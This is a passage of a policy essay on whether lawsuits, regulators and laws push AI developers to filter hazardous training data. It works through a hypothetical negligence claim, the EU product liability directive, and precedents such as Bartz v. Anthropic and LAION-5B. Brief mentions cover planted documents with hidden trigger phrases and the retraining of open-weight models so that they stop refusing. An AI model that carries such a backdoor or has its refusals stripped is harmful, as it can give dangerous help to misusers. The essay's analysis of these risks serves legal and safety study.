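Making the developer liable does lead it to invest. Let q be the chance that the risky course would turn out badly, H the resulting harm and r the chance that the AI is reliable. The client suffers harm if the risky course would turn out badly, the AI is unreliable and the coin toss favours the risky course. The developer's expected payment is therefore q × (1 − r) × H / 2. It keeps improving the AI until the cost of further reliability, per unit of r, reaches qH/2. With q at 30% and H at $20 million, one more percentage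 point of reliability is worth $30,000 to the developer each time an expert relies on the AI.

If the expert checks the advice and catches a share m of the errors, that incentive falls to (1 − m)qH/2. If the checks catch 80% of errors, the percentage point is worth only $6,000. De Chiara and colleagues show that better checking can make the AI less reliable than it should be. Like screening, checking gives the developer less reason to improve the data, but here the user does the work.

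Making the developer liable also affects the expert, who may check less and take more risks when someone else pays, though an expert who worries about reputation may sometimes become too cautious instead. The best rule therefore depends on how reliable the AI already is. While it is only moderately reliable, making the expert liable can be better if it gets the expert to check. Once the AI is good enough that nobody would check it, making the developer liable is always better, because the developer still has a reason to improve it.

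A compromise would make the developer liable only if the expert had checked. That encourages experts to check more than is worthwhile, sometimes just to shift liability to the developer. The compromise also stops working as the AI improves, because experts eventually stop checking and the developer is no longer liable for anything.

These results apply to some hazards in a corpus better than others. A planted falsehood makes an AI model less reliable, so a developer that pays for errors has a reason to remove it. Dangerous virology may make the AI model's answers more accurate, so a developer that pays only for errors would have no reason to remove it. The theoretical model also assumes that a liable developer always pays for the whole harm, so it sets s at 100% and ignores the limit on assets. It therefore overestimates the developer's incentive when a harm is hard to trace or exceeds what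 the developer can pay.

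## Could an injured person win a case about training data?

An injured person could win a case about training data, but probably only if the model supplied rare, dangerous knowledge that a known filter would have removed. Most other claims would depend on what the model did or how the developer tested it, and the court might never examine the training data.

Suppose a man with no scientific training uses an AI model to grow a dangerous bacterium and infects a colleague, Maria, who has never used the model. She recovers after months in hospital, but her medical bills and lost wages total $2 million. The man has no money, so she sues the model's developer, which trained the model on papers and web pages about such bacteria and never tried to filter them out.

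### Did the developer owe her any care?

Maria's claim belongs to tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful injuries. State judges have made most US tort law, so it varies from state to state. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. To prove negligence, Maria would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it broke that duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

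The duty doesn't depend on a contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. But courts are more reluctant to find a duty when somebody else does the harm. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) notes that people generally have no duty to stop a third party from hurting someone, with exceptions such as when they have actively increased the danger. Maria would say the developer did that by training the model on the dangerous papers.

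The developer would compare itself to a car dealer. Courts have ruled that dealers needn't check whether customers have driving licences, and some have shielded gun makers from claims over shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may have to limit developers' duty in some cases so that they don't withhold useful abilities. But he rejects the view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that developers should owe nothing when others misuse their models.

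Basing the claim on training data might help Maria. Many useful products would be at risk if developers had to pay whenever someone misused a capable model, while a duty to remove text about a few dangerous bacteria would put much less at risk.

### Was it careless not to filter?

Maria next has to say what the developer should have done differently. The filter described in *Deep Ignorance* is an obvious candidate, because it has been public since 2025 and used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

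According to Choi, an AI modeller can't plead ignorance of a common technique, and following industry standards is no defence if the whole industry is too lax. But courts wouldn't expect a modeller to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. Data filtering is somewhere in between. It is no longer just an academic idea, because OpenAI has used it on one open-weight model and Anthropic has tested its own version. But developers have said so little about how they filter that it is hard to call it an established practice.

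A court should also judge the developer by what it could have known when it trained and released the model. Maria's argument would be very weak against a model from 2023, but it should get stronger each year if more developers filter their training data.

Choi thinks a different standard, customary care, may suit AI better. Courts apply it to doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from established professional practice. A profession may have several accepted schools of thought, so under this standard a developer that relied on refusal training could defend itself by showing that other respectable developers do the same, and Maria would probably lose at this point.

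Courts might also expect little of the people who handle the data. Choi suggests that courts could hold a modeller to the standard of someone with the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, but hold an analyst who cleans training data only to the standard of a high school or college graduate. Companies might hire the people who compile and clean datasets as independent contractors and try to disclaim responsibility for the contractors' mistakes.

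Even under the ordinary standard, the developer has two good replies. It can say that the filter would have lost it customers, on top of the price of running it, and that it took other precautions. If the company kept the model on its own servers, trained it to refuse such requests and screened its answers, a jury might well think it had done enough. The second reply is weaker for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing.

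So if Maria's case involves biology and a recent open-weight model, the published filter is probably a precaution worth putting to a jury. It would be much less help to someone hurt by a hazard that no published filter can reliably find. Someone hurt by a model's abusive behaviour would find it even harder to win, because some experiments suggest that removing abusive text makes later safety training less effective.

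### What if Maria can't see the corpus?

Maria's lawyers can demand internal documents if the case gets far enough, but this is slow and expensive. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned, much as courts already allow for some accidents that rarely happen without negligence.

He says a malfunction could be defined as a model doing something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, violating clear expectations of safety, or behaving in a way its developer specifically meant to prevent. A chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide would plainly qualify. Maria's case is harder because the model answered a question correctly, but it might qualify if the developer had meant the model to refuse.

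If it did, the jury could find for Maria without hearing anything about training data. That would help her, but her lawyers would have less reason to find out what the company knew about its corpus. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this drawback but replies that lawyers still have a reason to look, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase the damages. He adds that the first suits against chatbot companies contain detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

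In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law is too narrow for AI. He expects courts to ask whether a developer took the standard precautions, but not whether it should have released the model at all, just as they ask whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk.

Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania case holding that a company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, one judge said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there at all. The disagreement matters for models that behave dangerously in ways nobody can yet prevent. It matters less to Maria, because failing to filter is a specific omission, and even Weil's narrow version of negligence could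 cover it once filtering became standard.

### Would a filter have prevented the injury?

Maria must also show that, more likely than not, she would have escaped injury if the developer had filtered its data. To prove causation, it isn't enough to show that the model helped the man or that the developer was careless in some way. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observes that scholars writing about AI liability have largely sidestepped causation. Weil argues that this requirement will make it hard to hold AI developers liable for negligence.

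The experiments suggest that Maria's chances depend heavily on the hazard and the filter. On the harder biology test in *Deep Ignorance*, a filter combining keywords and a classifier removed about 94% of the model's score above chance. Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge removed about a third. In the image-model experiment, removing unsafe pictures prevented only about a fifth of unsafe outputs. If a court treated these figures as rough probabilities, only the first would exceed the 50% that Maria needs.

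The figures aren't really probabilities of this kind. A multiple-choice test is very different from growing a bacterium, and a model that lost a third of its knowledge might be useless to a novice who needs every step. But the figures suggest that a claimant has a much better case over rare facts than over behaviour a model can pick up from almost any text.

Maria doesn't have to find the page the model learned from, so it matters less that the methods for tracing outputs to training data give conflicting results. The best evidence would be a second model trained with the filter. Nobody is likely to train a second leading model for a $2 million lawsuit, so her expert would have to extrapolate from smaller ones. The developer's expert would reply that the man could have found the same instructions with a search engine or a rival's model.

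Maria must also prove which model the man used. The developer may have a record of the conversation if it runs the model on its own servers. If the man downloaded an open-weight model, the only evidence may be on his computer. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards the riskier kind of release, although a negligence rule partly offsets this because releasing a model that way without good reason can itself be careless. The developer with the weakest excuse for not filtering may therefore also be the hardest to connect to Maria's injury.

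### Does the man's crime let the developer off?

Courts also ask whether the injury is too remote from the carelessness. The developer would argue that the man's crime broke the link between them. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts now tend to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable, but they admit that judges use "foreseeable" rather flexibly.

A developer would struggle to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of its models had reached that point. Developers' own warnings therefore help Maria's case. Choi notes that a developer would have a better argument if someone else had retrained its model so that it behaved very differently. That could protect a company whose open-weight model reached the man in an altered form,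 even if the dangerous knowledge came from the original training data.

Choi gives much less weight to the argument that the model itself broke the causal link by acting unpredictably. California ruled out this defence in 2025 by passing AB 316, which stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

### Which losses count?

Maria's injury is physical, so the law clearly covers it, along with her medical bills and lost wages. But many other victims of hazardous data would have no negligence claim, however careless the developer had been. Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss and limit claims for distress without physical injury. Choi adds that scholars have long complained that courts dismiss privacy harms as too diffuse and speculative.

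If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, current negligence law may leave nobody liable, since the agent isn't a legal person and the developer owes no duty to prevent that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". He wants courts to recognize that developers have a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. That would help the defrauded customer, but it would be less useful to someone whose medical history a model repeats to a stranger, unless a person who repeated it would also be committing a crime or an intentional tort.

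Even if Maria is right on every point, she may never get a judgment. Most tort claims settle, and those that don't can take years. If her case settled, she would get some money, but other developers still wouldn't know whether the law required them to filter their training data.

### Weil's alternative

Under Weil's proposal, Maria would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Weil wants courts to apply to frontier AI the form of strict liability that covers keeping a tiger or blasting rock with dynamite, where the person responsible has to pay for the harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. Maria would have to prove that the model's dangerous abilities led to her injury, but not that a filter would have prevented it. The training data might never come up at trial, but the developer would still have a reason to filter it if that were the cheapest way to avoid such claims.

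Existing law makes it difficult to win a case under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Courts rarely add activities to this category, and they generally apply the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. An influential summary of American tort law also excludes activities in common use, which could rule out AI development as more companies build powerful models.

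Ramakrishnan's main objection is that AI also benefits people who don't pay for it. If a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's digital wallet, a general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. Yet the developer collects little of the benefit when thousands of other beginners learn to program. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused an answer about safe doses of medicine might make the model avoid the subject.

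Ramakrishnan quotes the reply in Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that the government should directly subsidize the useful kinds of AI development. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change what a company lets its model output about medicine, because the company would receive the money either way. Only a subsidy for particular abilities would, and it would be very hard to design.

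The same problem arises with training data. A paper on a dangerous bacterium may also help someone develop a treatment, and a developer that pays for the harm but can't charge for all the benefit might remove too much data. This objection is weak for material with almost no legitimate use, such as images of child abuse. Strict liability is therefore easier to defend for some parts of a corpus than for others, but Weil's proposed rule applies to models, not their training data.

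Weil relies on punitive damages in near misses to charge developers for the risk of disasters whose damages no company could pay. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion and there were 1,000 cases like Maria's for every epidemic, adding $1 billion to each award would make developers pay for the whole risk. If there were only ten such cases per epidemic, each award would need an extra $100 billion, and the first one could bankrupt the developer.

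This would give a developer a strong reason to remove the text before a disaster. But the court would first have to estimate the chance of an epidemic, and Weil admits that methods for this still need work. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of the compensation, and an extra $1 billion would be 500 times Maria's $2 million.

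### Ball's case against lawsuits

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks courts are the wrong place to settle these questions. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), he links American innovation to limits on liability. He notes that software companies have mostly escaped tort claims, partly because software seldom causes physical harm directly and partly because nobody has agreed what careful programming means. Ball fears that judges and juries will gradually expand AI liability without any vote, as they did with liability for ordinary products.

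Ball would let companies and their customers divide the risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. Readers of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, objected that someone like Maria has no contract with anyone. If she can't sue, the law in effect makes her pay for her injury, even though she could do the least to prevent it.

Ball answers that contracts can include compensation for bystanders and that safety advocates focus too much on this kind of harm. Such terms wouldn't help Maria much, because a man planning a crime has no reason to pay for terms that protect his victim, and the developer has little reason to offer them unless it would otherwise be liable. Ball concedes that contracts probably can't deal with catastrophes.

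A better argument against liability is that it may not work very well. Ball says the evidence suggests that managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme risks because the possible losses are too large to plan for. One reader who defended negligence liability agreed it may not be very effective against such risks, but still thought making companies pay was one of the better tools available. That seems reasonable for harms like Maria's, which are serious but small enough for a company to pay for.

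Ball also suggests a safe harbour, which would protect developers from most claims if they followed published standards. Juries would lose their current power to decide that an industry's standards are too low, so companies would have a strong interest in keeping the standards easy to meet. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), called safe harbours risky because nobody yet knows how large the dangers are or which precautions work. It thought the case for liability was especially strong when the victim is a third party.

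The effect on training data would depend on what the standards required. If they required testing and refusal training but not filtering, a developer could leave the dangerous papers in its corpus and owe Maria nothing. A filtering requirement would give developers a much clearer reason to filter than negligence law does now.

### The same claim in Europe

Now suppose Maria lives in Germany and the developer first offers its model in the EU in January 2027. She could sue under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. A model that reached the market earlier stays under the previous rules, from 1985.

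The directive defines software as a product. Its preamble treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers, but adds that information isn't a product. A company that only sells a collection of text might therefore escape liability, and an AI developer might argue that a harmful answer is only information. If the developer has no base in the EU, Maria can also claim against its importer or authorized representative there.

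**Defect.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and its reasonably foreseeable use. Maria would argue that people are entitled to expect a model not to help a novice grow a dangerous bacterium. She couldn't win just by pointing to a rival's model trained on filtered data, because the directive says a product isn't defective solely because a better one exists.

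**Evidence.** If Maria shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can require that the evidence be easy to understand. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Maria is therefore unlikely to get trillions of tokens of training data, but she might get the filtering records or the results of a search for particular terms. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective.

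The court also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. So if the law ever required developers to filter certain material, a victim could rely on a developer's failure to filter it.

**Causation.** Once Maria proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect. In especially technical cases, if she faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, she need only show that it is likely. This makes a real difference in Germany, where courts normally require something closer to certainty. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

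Under the directive, liability depends on whether the defect caused the injury, and the defect could simply be that the model helps instead of refusing. Maria then wouldn't have to prove that a filter would have prevented her injury, which is the hardest part of her American claim. But the developer could also fix that defect by training the model to refuse, without changing its corpus.

The developer's liability doesn't shrink when someone else, here the criminal, also contributed to the damage. But Maria would still have to prove that the model was defective, and the developer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a general-purpose product to be safe when a criminal uses it.

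**State of knowledge.** A developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would probably fail if the defect were dangerous biological knowledge, since published tests can measure a model's knowledge of dangerous organisms. It could succeed if the defect came from a planted document with an unknown trigger phrase. If the developer keeps control of the model, for example by hosting and updating it, the court also considers what became discoverable while the developer had control. Countries may keep existing laws that remove this defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so.

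**Open-weight models.** The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university's research model could qualify. A company that gives away a model as part of its business probably couldn't, because supply can be commercial under the directive even when it is free of charge. A firm that builds a product on the university's model can also be liable for defects in that model, as can a firm that substantially modifies a model and puts the new version on the market.

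**Damage.** Only people, not companies, can claim. EU liability law covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and destruction or corruption of personal files. Maria's injury qualifies. A leak of someone's medical history doesn't count as destroying or corrupting data, though separate EU privacy law applies. Financial loss isn't covered unless it follows from one of the listed kinds of damage.

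### Proposals to change the rules

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. For high-risk systems, a claimant could have cited training data that failed the quality requirements in the EU's AI Act as evidence of fault. Those requirements mainly cover errors, bias and fitness for purpose, so accurate but dangerous biology data might have met them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and in October 2026 there was again a dispute over whether to revive it.

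In the US, nobody has settled whether an AI model counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under federal rules based on product liability. That might not make Maria's case much easier to prove, because American courts usually decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, as they do in negligence cases. A filtered model that worked almost as well would be good evidence that a safer design was possible.

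Another federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would create a duty of care for AI developers. According to a law firm's summary that Ramakrishnan quotes, they would have to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty through rules. The proposal would also override some state law. If that included state negligence claims, Maria could lose her case without gaining protection from the new duty, because she isn't a user.

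There were also wider federal proposals in 2025 to block state AI rules for ten years. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, supported them because he thought conflicting state liability rules would hurt small developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that blocking state rules would leave a regulatory vacuum.

California lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and companion-chatbot bills in Michigan and Florida would let children or their guardians sue. These measures address how chatbots interact with their users, so they would do little for someone in Maria's position. Proposals from 2026 also include New Jersey's bill A5607 and Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act. A new liability law would help most with claims about training data if it gave victims access to filtering records or spared them from proving what a filter would have prevented.

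### Which hazards do these laws reach?

The table compares American negligence law with the new EU directive for the main hazards in a corpus.

| Hazard | US negligence | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical knowledge | Covers physical injury if a filter would probably have prevented it | Covers physical injury if the model is defective, with no need to prove what a filter would have done |
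| Sexual images of children | Often misses distress without physical injury | Covers medically recognized psychological harm if a defective model caused it |
| Private data | Often misses leaks | Misses leaks, which fall under privacy law |
| Planted documents | Often misses purely financial loss | Covers damaged personal files but not a company's losses, and the developer may prove that nobody could have found the defect |
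| Material that teaches unsafe behaviour | Covers suicide and physical injury, but the link to the data is hard to prove | Covers these and psychological illness, and may presume a defect after an obvious malfunction |

American negligence law is more likely than the EU directive to make a developer defend its choice of data, because the claimant has to identify something the developer should have done. But a case seldom gets that far unless someone suffers physical injury and experts can say what a filter would have changed. The EU directive should help more victims, though it mostly lets the developer choose how to make the model safe. A developer that runs a model on its own servers will often choose refusal training or screening. Those safeguards are weaker for open-weight models, so the directive is more likely to change the training data of commercial ones.

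Neither law helps people much if their photographs or medical records are in a corpus but no model has reproduced them yet. Negligence law requires an actual injury, and the directive requires damage from a defective product, so objecting to being in the corpus is not enough.

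## Have lawsuits and penalties already changed what developers train on?

Lawsuits have changed where some developers get their books and music, but there is little sign that they have made anyone remove dangerous material. Most of the evidence comes from copyright cases, in which an owner can sue simply because someone made a copy, without showing the injury that a negligence claim requires.

### How Anthropic got its books

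The fullest record comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit three authors filed in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021, soon after Anthropic started, one of its founders downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. The company downloaded at least five million more copies from the pirate site Library Genesis that June, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog".

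Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to find another source. He wrote to a few publishers about licences, let those conversations lapse, and bought millions of print books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

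This began six months before the authors sued Anthropic. Other writers had already sued OpenAI and Meta in 2023, so Anthropic could see that it might be sued too. Fear of legal action was therefore probably the main cause, though no court had yet ordered the company to do anything.

Anthropic's selection of books hardly changed. The scanned collection included every title by the three authors that Anthropic had earlier pirated, and the company also kept the pirated files. If Anthropic had paid for a copy, a manual on growing dangerous bacteria would have been as acceptable as a novel.

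Alsup's ruling in June 2025 supported this approach. US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Alsup held that training a language model on the books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He also rejected the argument that authors had lost income from training licences, because he thought copyright gave them no right to that market. Under the ruling, a developer can buy a used book and train on it without paying the author.

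### The $1.5 billion settlement

The two sides settled two months later, with payment only for the pirated copies. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) set the sum at $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 in the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works, which comes to about $3,100 per work before legal fees and other costs.

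That is about one work for every 15 files that Anthropic downloaded. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* explains that many files were duplicates or weren't books, and that many titles had no timely US copyright registration. The court had also refused to let the owners of titles in Books3 sue as a group, because the Books3 records didn't reliably identify the books and their authors.

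Anthropic had good reason to settle. US copyright law normally lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. For 482,460 works, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic's revenue was over $1 billion a year, according to Alsup's order, so the maximum award could have bankrupted it. The settlement was about 2% of that maximum.

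Anthropic also paid roughly 200 times what it would have cost to buy the books. At an assumed $15 each, used copies of all 482,460 would have come to about $7 million. Buying would have been cheaper on average even for a company that expected to get away with piracy 19 times out of 20.

Anthropic has since grown so fast that, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it takes in the settlement's $1.5 billion in about eight days. Authors were expected to receive their first payments in the week of November 23, 2026, more than five years after the first downloads, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the official website for claimants. These payments would cover about 70% of each award, with the rest due after Anthropic's last instalment.

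The agreement also required Anthropic to destroy the files from the two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. It could keep the scanned books. Some authors wanted the court to make Anthropic delete its models too, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that this went beyond the settlement.

Destroying the files may not have changed the training data of any product. Anthropic states in the settlement agreement that no commercial model had any part of either library in its training corpus, although ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the payments as compensation for training Claude on pirated copies. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained various language models on parts of both libraries. His finding and Anthropic's statement can both be true only if those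 models never went on sale. Anthropic's statement doesn't mention Books3.

The settlement still gives Anthropic a reason to be careful in future. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) stresses that the authors gave up only claims about copying before late August 2025. They can still sue over later copying or over anything a model outputs.

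### Other copyright cases

Courts disagree on whether training itself is legal. Contreras (2026), a law professor's summary of the rulings, contrasts Alsup's decision with *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which another judge in the same district thought training on protected books would usually not be fair use. Meta won anyway, because the authors suing it had not developed the right arguments.

On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool using material derived from summaries in Westlaw, a legal database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but lawyers expect to test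 the reasoning in chatbot cases almost immediately.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, responded to the ruling with Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, which favours broader fair use, instead argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges had misunderstood when a summary is too close to the underlying idea to be protected. The ruling came too late to change what Ross trained on, because the startup had closed in January 2021, less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued it. Ross blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

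Music may offer a clearer example of a lawsuit changing a corpus. The big record companies sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Warner Music later settled with both and planned to launch joint music platforms with them in 2026, PYMNTS reports. When Suno announced its deal in November 2025, it said it would release models trained on licensed music and then retire its existing ones. That would replace the training data itself, though the change again concerned who owned the songs.

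Copyright disputes also affect which web pages developers can collect. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examines C4, a widely used public corpus made from Common Crawl. Within a year, website owners had put about 5% of its text off limits to AI crawlers, including at least 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. A developer that follows these restrictions loses newspapers and reference sites much faster than abandoned forums, so its corpus could become slightly more hazardous.

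*The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) points out that large companies also respond to legal uncertainty by signing exclusive deals with publishers, which smaller developers can't afford. Lawsuits also encourage secrecy. Anthropic gave lawyers for the authors suing it a spreadsheet of what was in its training data, then demanded it back. A developer that fears copyright claims will be reluctant to publish its sources, which makes it harder for anyone to check them for hazards.

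### Why copyright claims are so effective

The *Bartz* authors had three advantages over most people harmed by a corpus. First, registration and book numbers identified the owners, so the administrator could contact people connected with nearly all the works. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Second, the law sets a range of damages for each work, so nobody had to calculate each author's loss. Third, the pirated files were the evidence, and the authors never alleged that Claude had reproduced their books for anyone.

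The table shows which other kinds of material share these features under US law.

| Material | Who can claim | Sum fixed by law | Is having a copy enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated book | Its registered owner | Usually $750 to $150,000 per work | Yes, unless the copying is fair use |
| Image of child abuse | The person shown, if anyone can identify them | $150,000 per victim | Yes, if the holder knows what it is |
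| Private record | The person described, who may never find out | Only under some laws | Sometimes |
| Paper on a dangerous virus | Nobody, until someone is hurt | None | No |

A claim over dangerous knowledge in training data has none of the three advantages. Nobody has been injured yet, a paper containing such knowledge is usually legal to own, and each future victim would have to prove separately how the paper led to their injury. The paper's publisher might well sue over the copying, but a licence to train on the paper would settle that.

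Legislators can create some of these advantages where they don't exist. An Illinois law on biometric data, such as measurements of faces, sets damages of $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action under the law, a large sum for a harm that few users would have noticed. In November 2021, Facebook announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit was at most one of the causes.

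Fixed damages could also work for hazardous pages, but somebody would have to list the pages first. A court can check whether a book is on a register, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether each of a million biology papers was dangerous enough to justify damages.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion images, in March 2022. The index contains captions and links, not the pictures themselves. Developers used it to train image models, including early versions of Stable Diffusion.

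In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Thiel had compared images in the index with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and searched for pictures that resembled the matches. He found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organizations confirmed 1,008. That is fewer than one in a million of the images, though Thiel warned that the method would miss many.

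LAION withdrew the index as the report came out, within days of the finding. About eight months later, in August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and Stanford.

Criminal law alone doesn't explain the timing. Distributing such images was already a serious crime when LAION released the index, and fingerprinting software had existed for more than a decade. In December 2023, it became widely known that the index linked to them. The publicity embarrassed LAION, but it also made the criminal law much more threatening, even without a prosecution, because LAION could no longer plead ignorance if it kept distributing the links.

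With the lists of hashes, LAION's staff didn't need to look through billions of pictures for abuse, which they could not lawfully have done. Without the lists, LAION might have had to abandon the index or use a classifier to guess which pictures showed abuse. I therefore think publicity made the withdrawal fast, criminal law made it unavoidable, and the lists made a cleaned version possible.

Cleaning the index did not change models already trained on the old one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face, a popular download site, until August 2024, when the company Runway removed it without explanation. By then, people had copied it widely.

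Customers, however, had pushed Stability AI to filter its data less strictly. In November 2022, a year before Thiel's report, the company had trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on a version of the data with strict filtering for adult content. Users complained, and the company found that the filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people. It loosened the filter two weeks later in version 2.1. No law had required the strict filter, and no court penalized Stability AI for loosening it.

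### When a regulator orders deletion

A regulator can also make a company delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this to Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photographs. The commission alleged that from September 2017 the company had used faces from users' pictures to develop face-recognition software, which it sold to other businesses. The commission also alleged that the company had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts until at least October 2019, despite promising to delete them.

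Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photographs, the face data of users who had not agreed to its use, and any models it had developed with users' pictures. It paid no fine. The law clearly caused this deletion, but it came more than three years after the alleged misuse began. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a replacement in September 2020 that used no data from Ever users.

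A deletion order costs a developer the value of its model, even if no one can prove much harm. That could be a powerful threat to a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but the size of the loss might also make a regulator hesitate when only a small share of the training data is at issue. Deletion is also much less useful once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

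### What liability has done in other industries

Few AI cases have ended, so the best evidence on how liability affects companies comes from studies of other industries. These studies have found that liability can make companies more careful and can also drive products off the market.

The closest parallel for harm to outsiders is pollution. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a 1998 US Supreme Court decision that made it harder in some parts of the country to make parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution. They compared plants whose parents gained protection with plants whose parents already had it. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants without an increase in production, mainly because the companies spent less on pollution control.

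This supports the theory that companies take less care when someone else pays for the harm. But US plants must report their toxic emissions, and investigators can often trace a chemical in the soil to a particular site. Developers report nothing comparable about their training data, so liability for hazardous pages would probably have a weaker effect.

Precautions that satisfy a court may also do little good. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared active-duty US soldiers, who could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who could. They also studied hospital closures on military bases, which moved some soldiers to civilian hospitals where they could sue. Immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Frakes and Gruber call this evidence suggestive, but it gives some support to Wentworth's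 worry about precautions that mainly protect against lawsuits.

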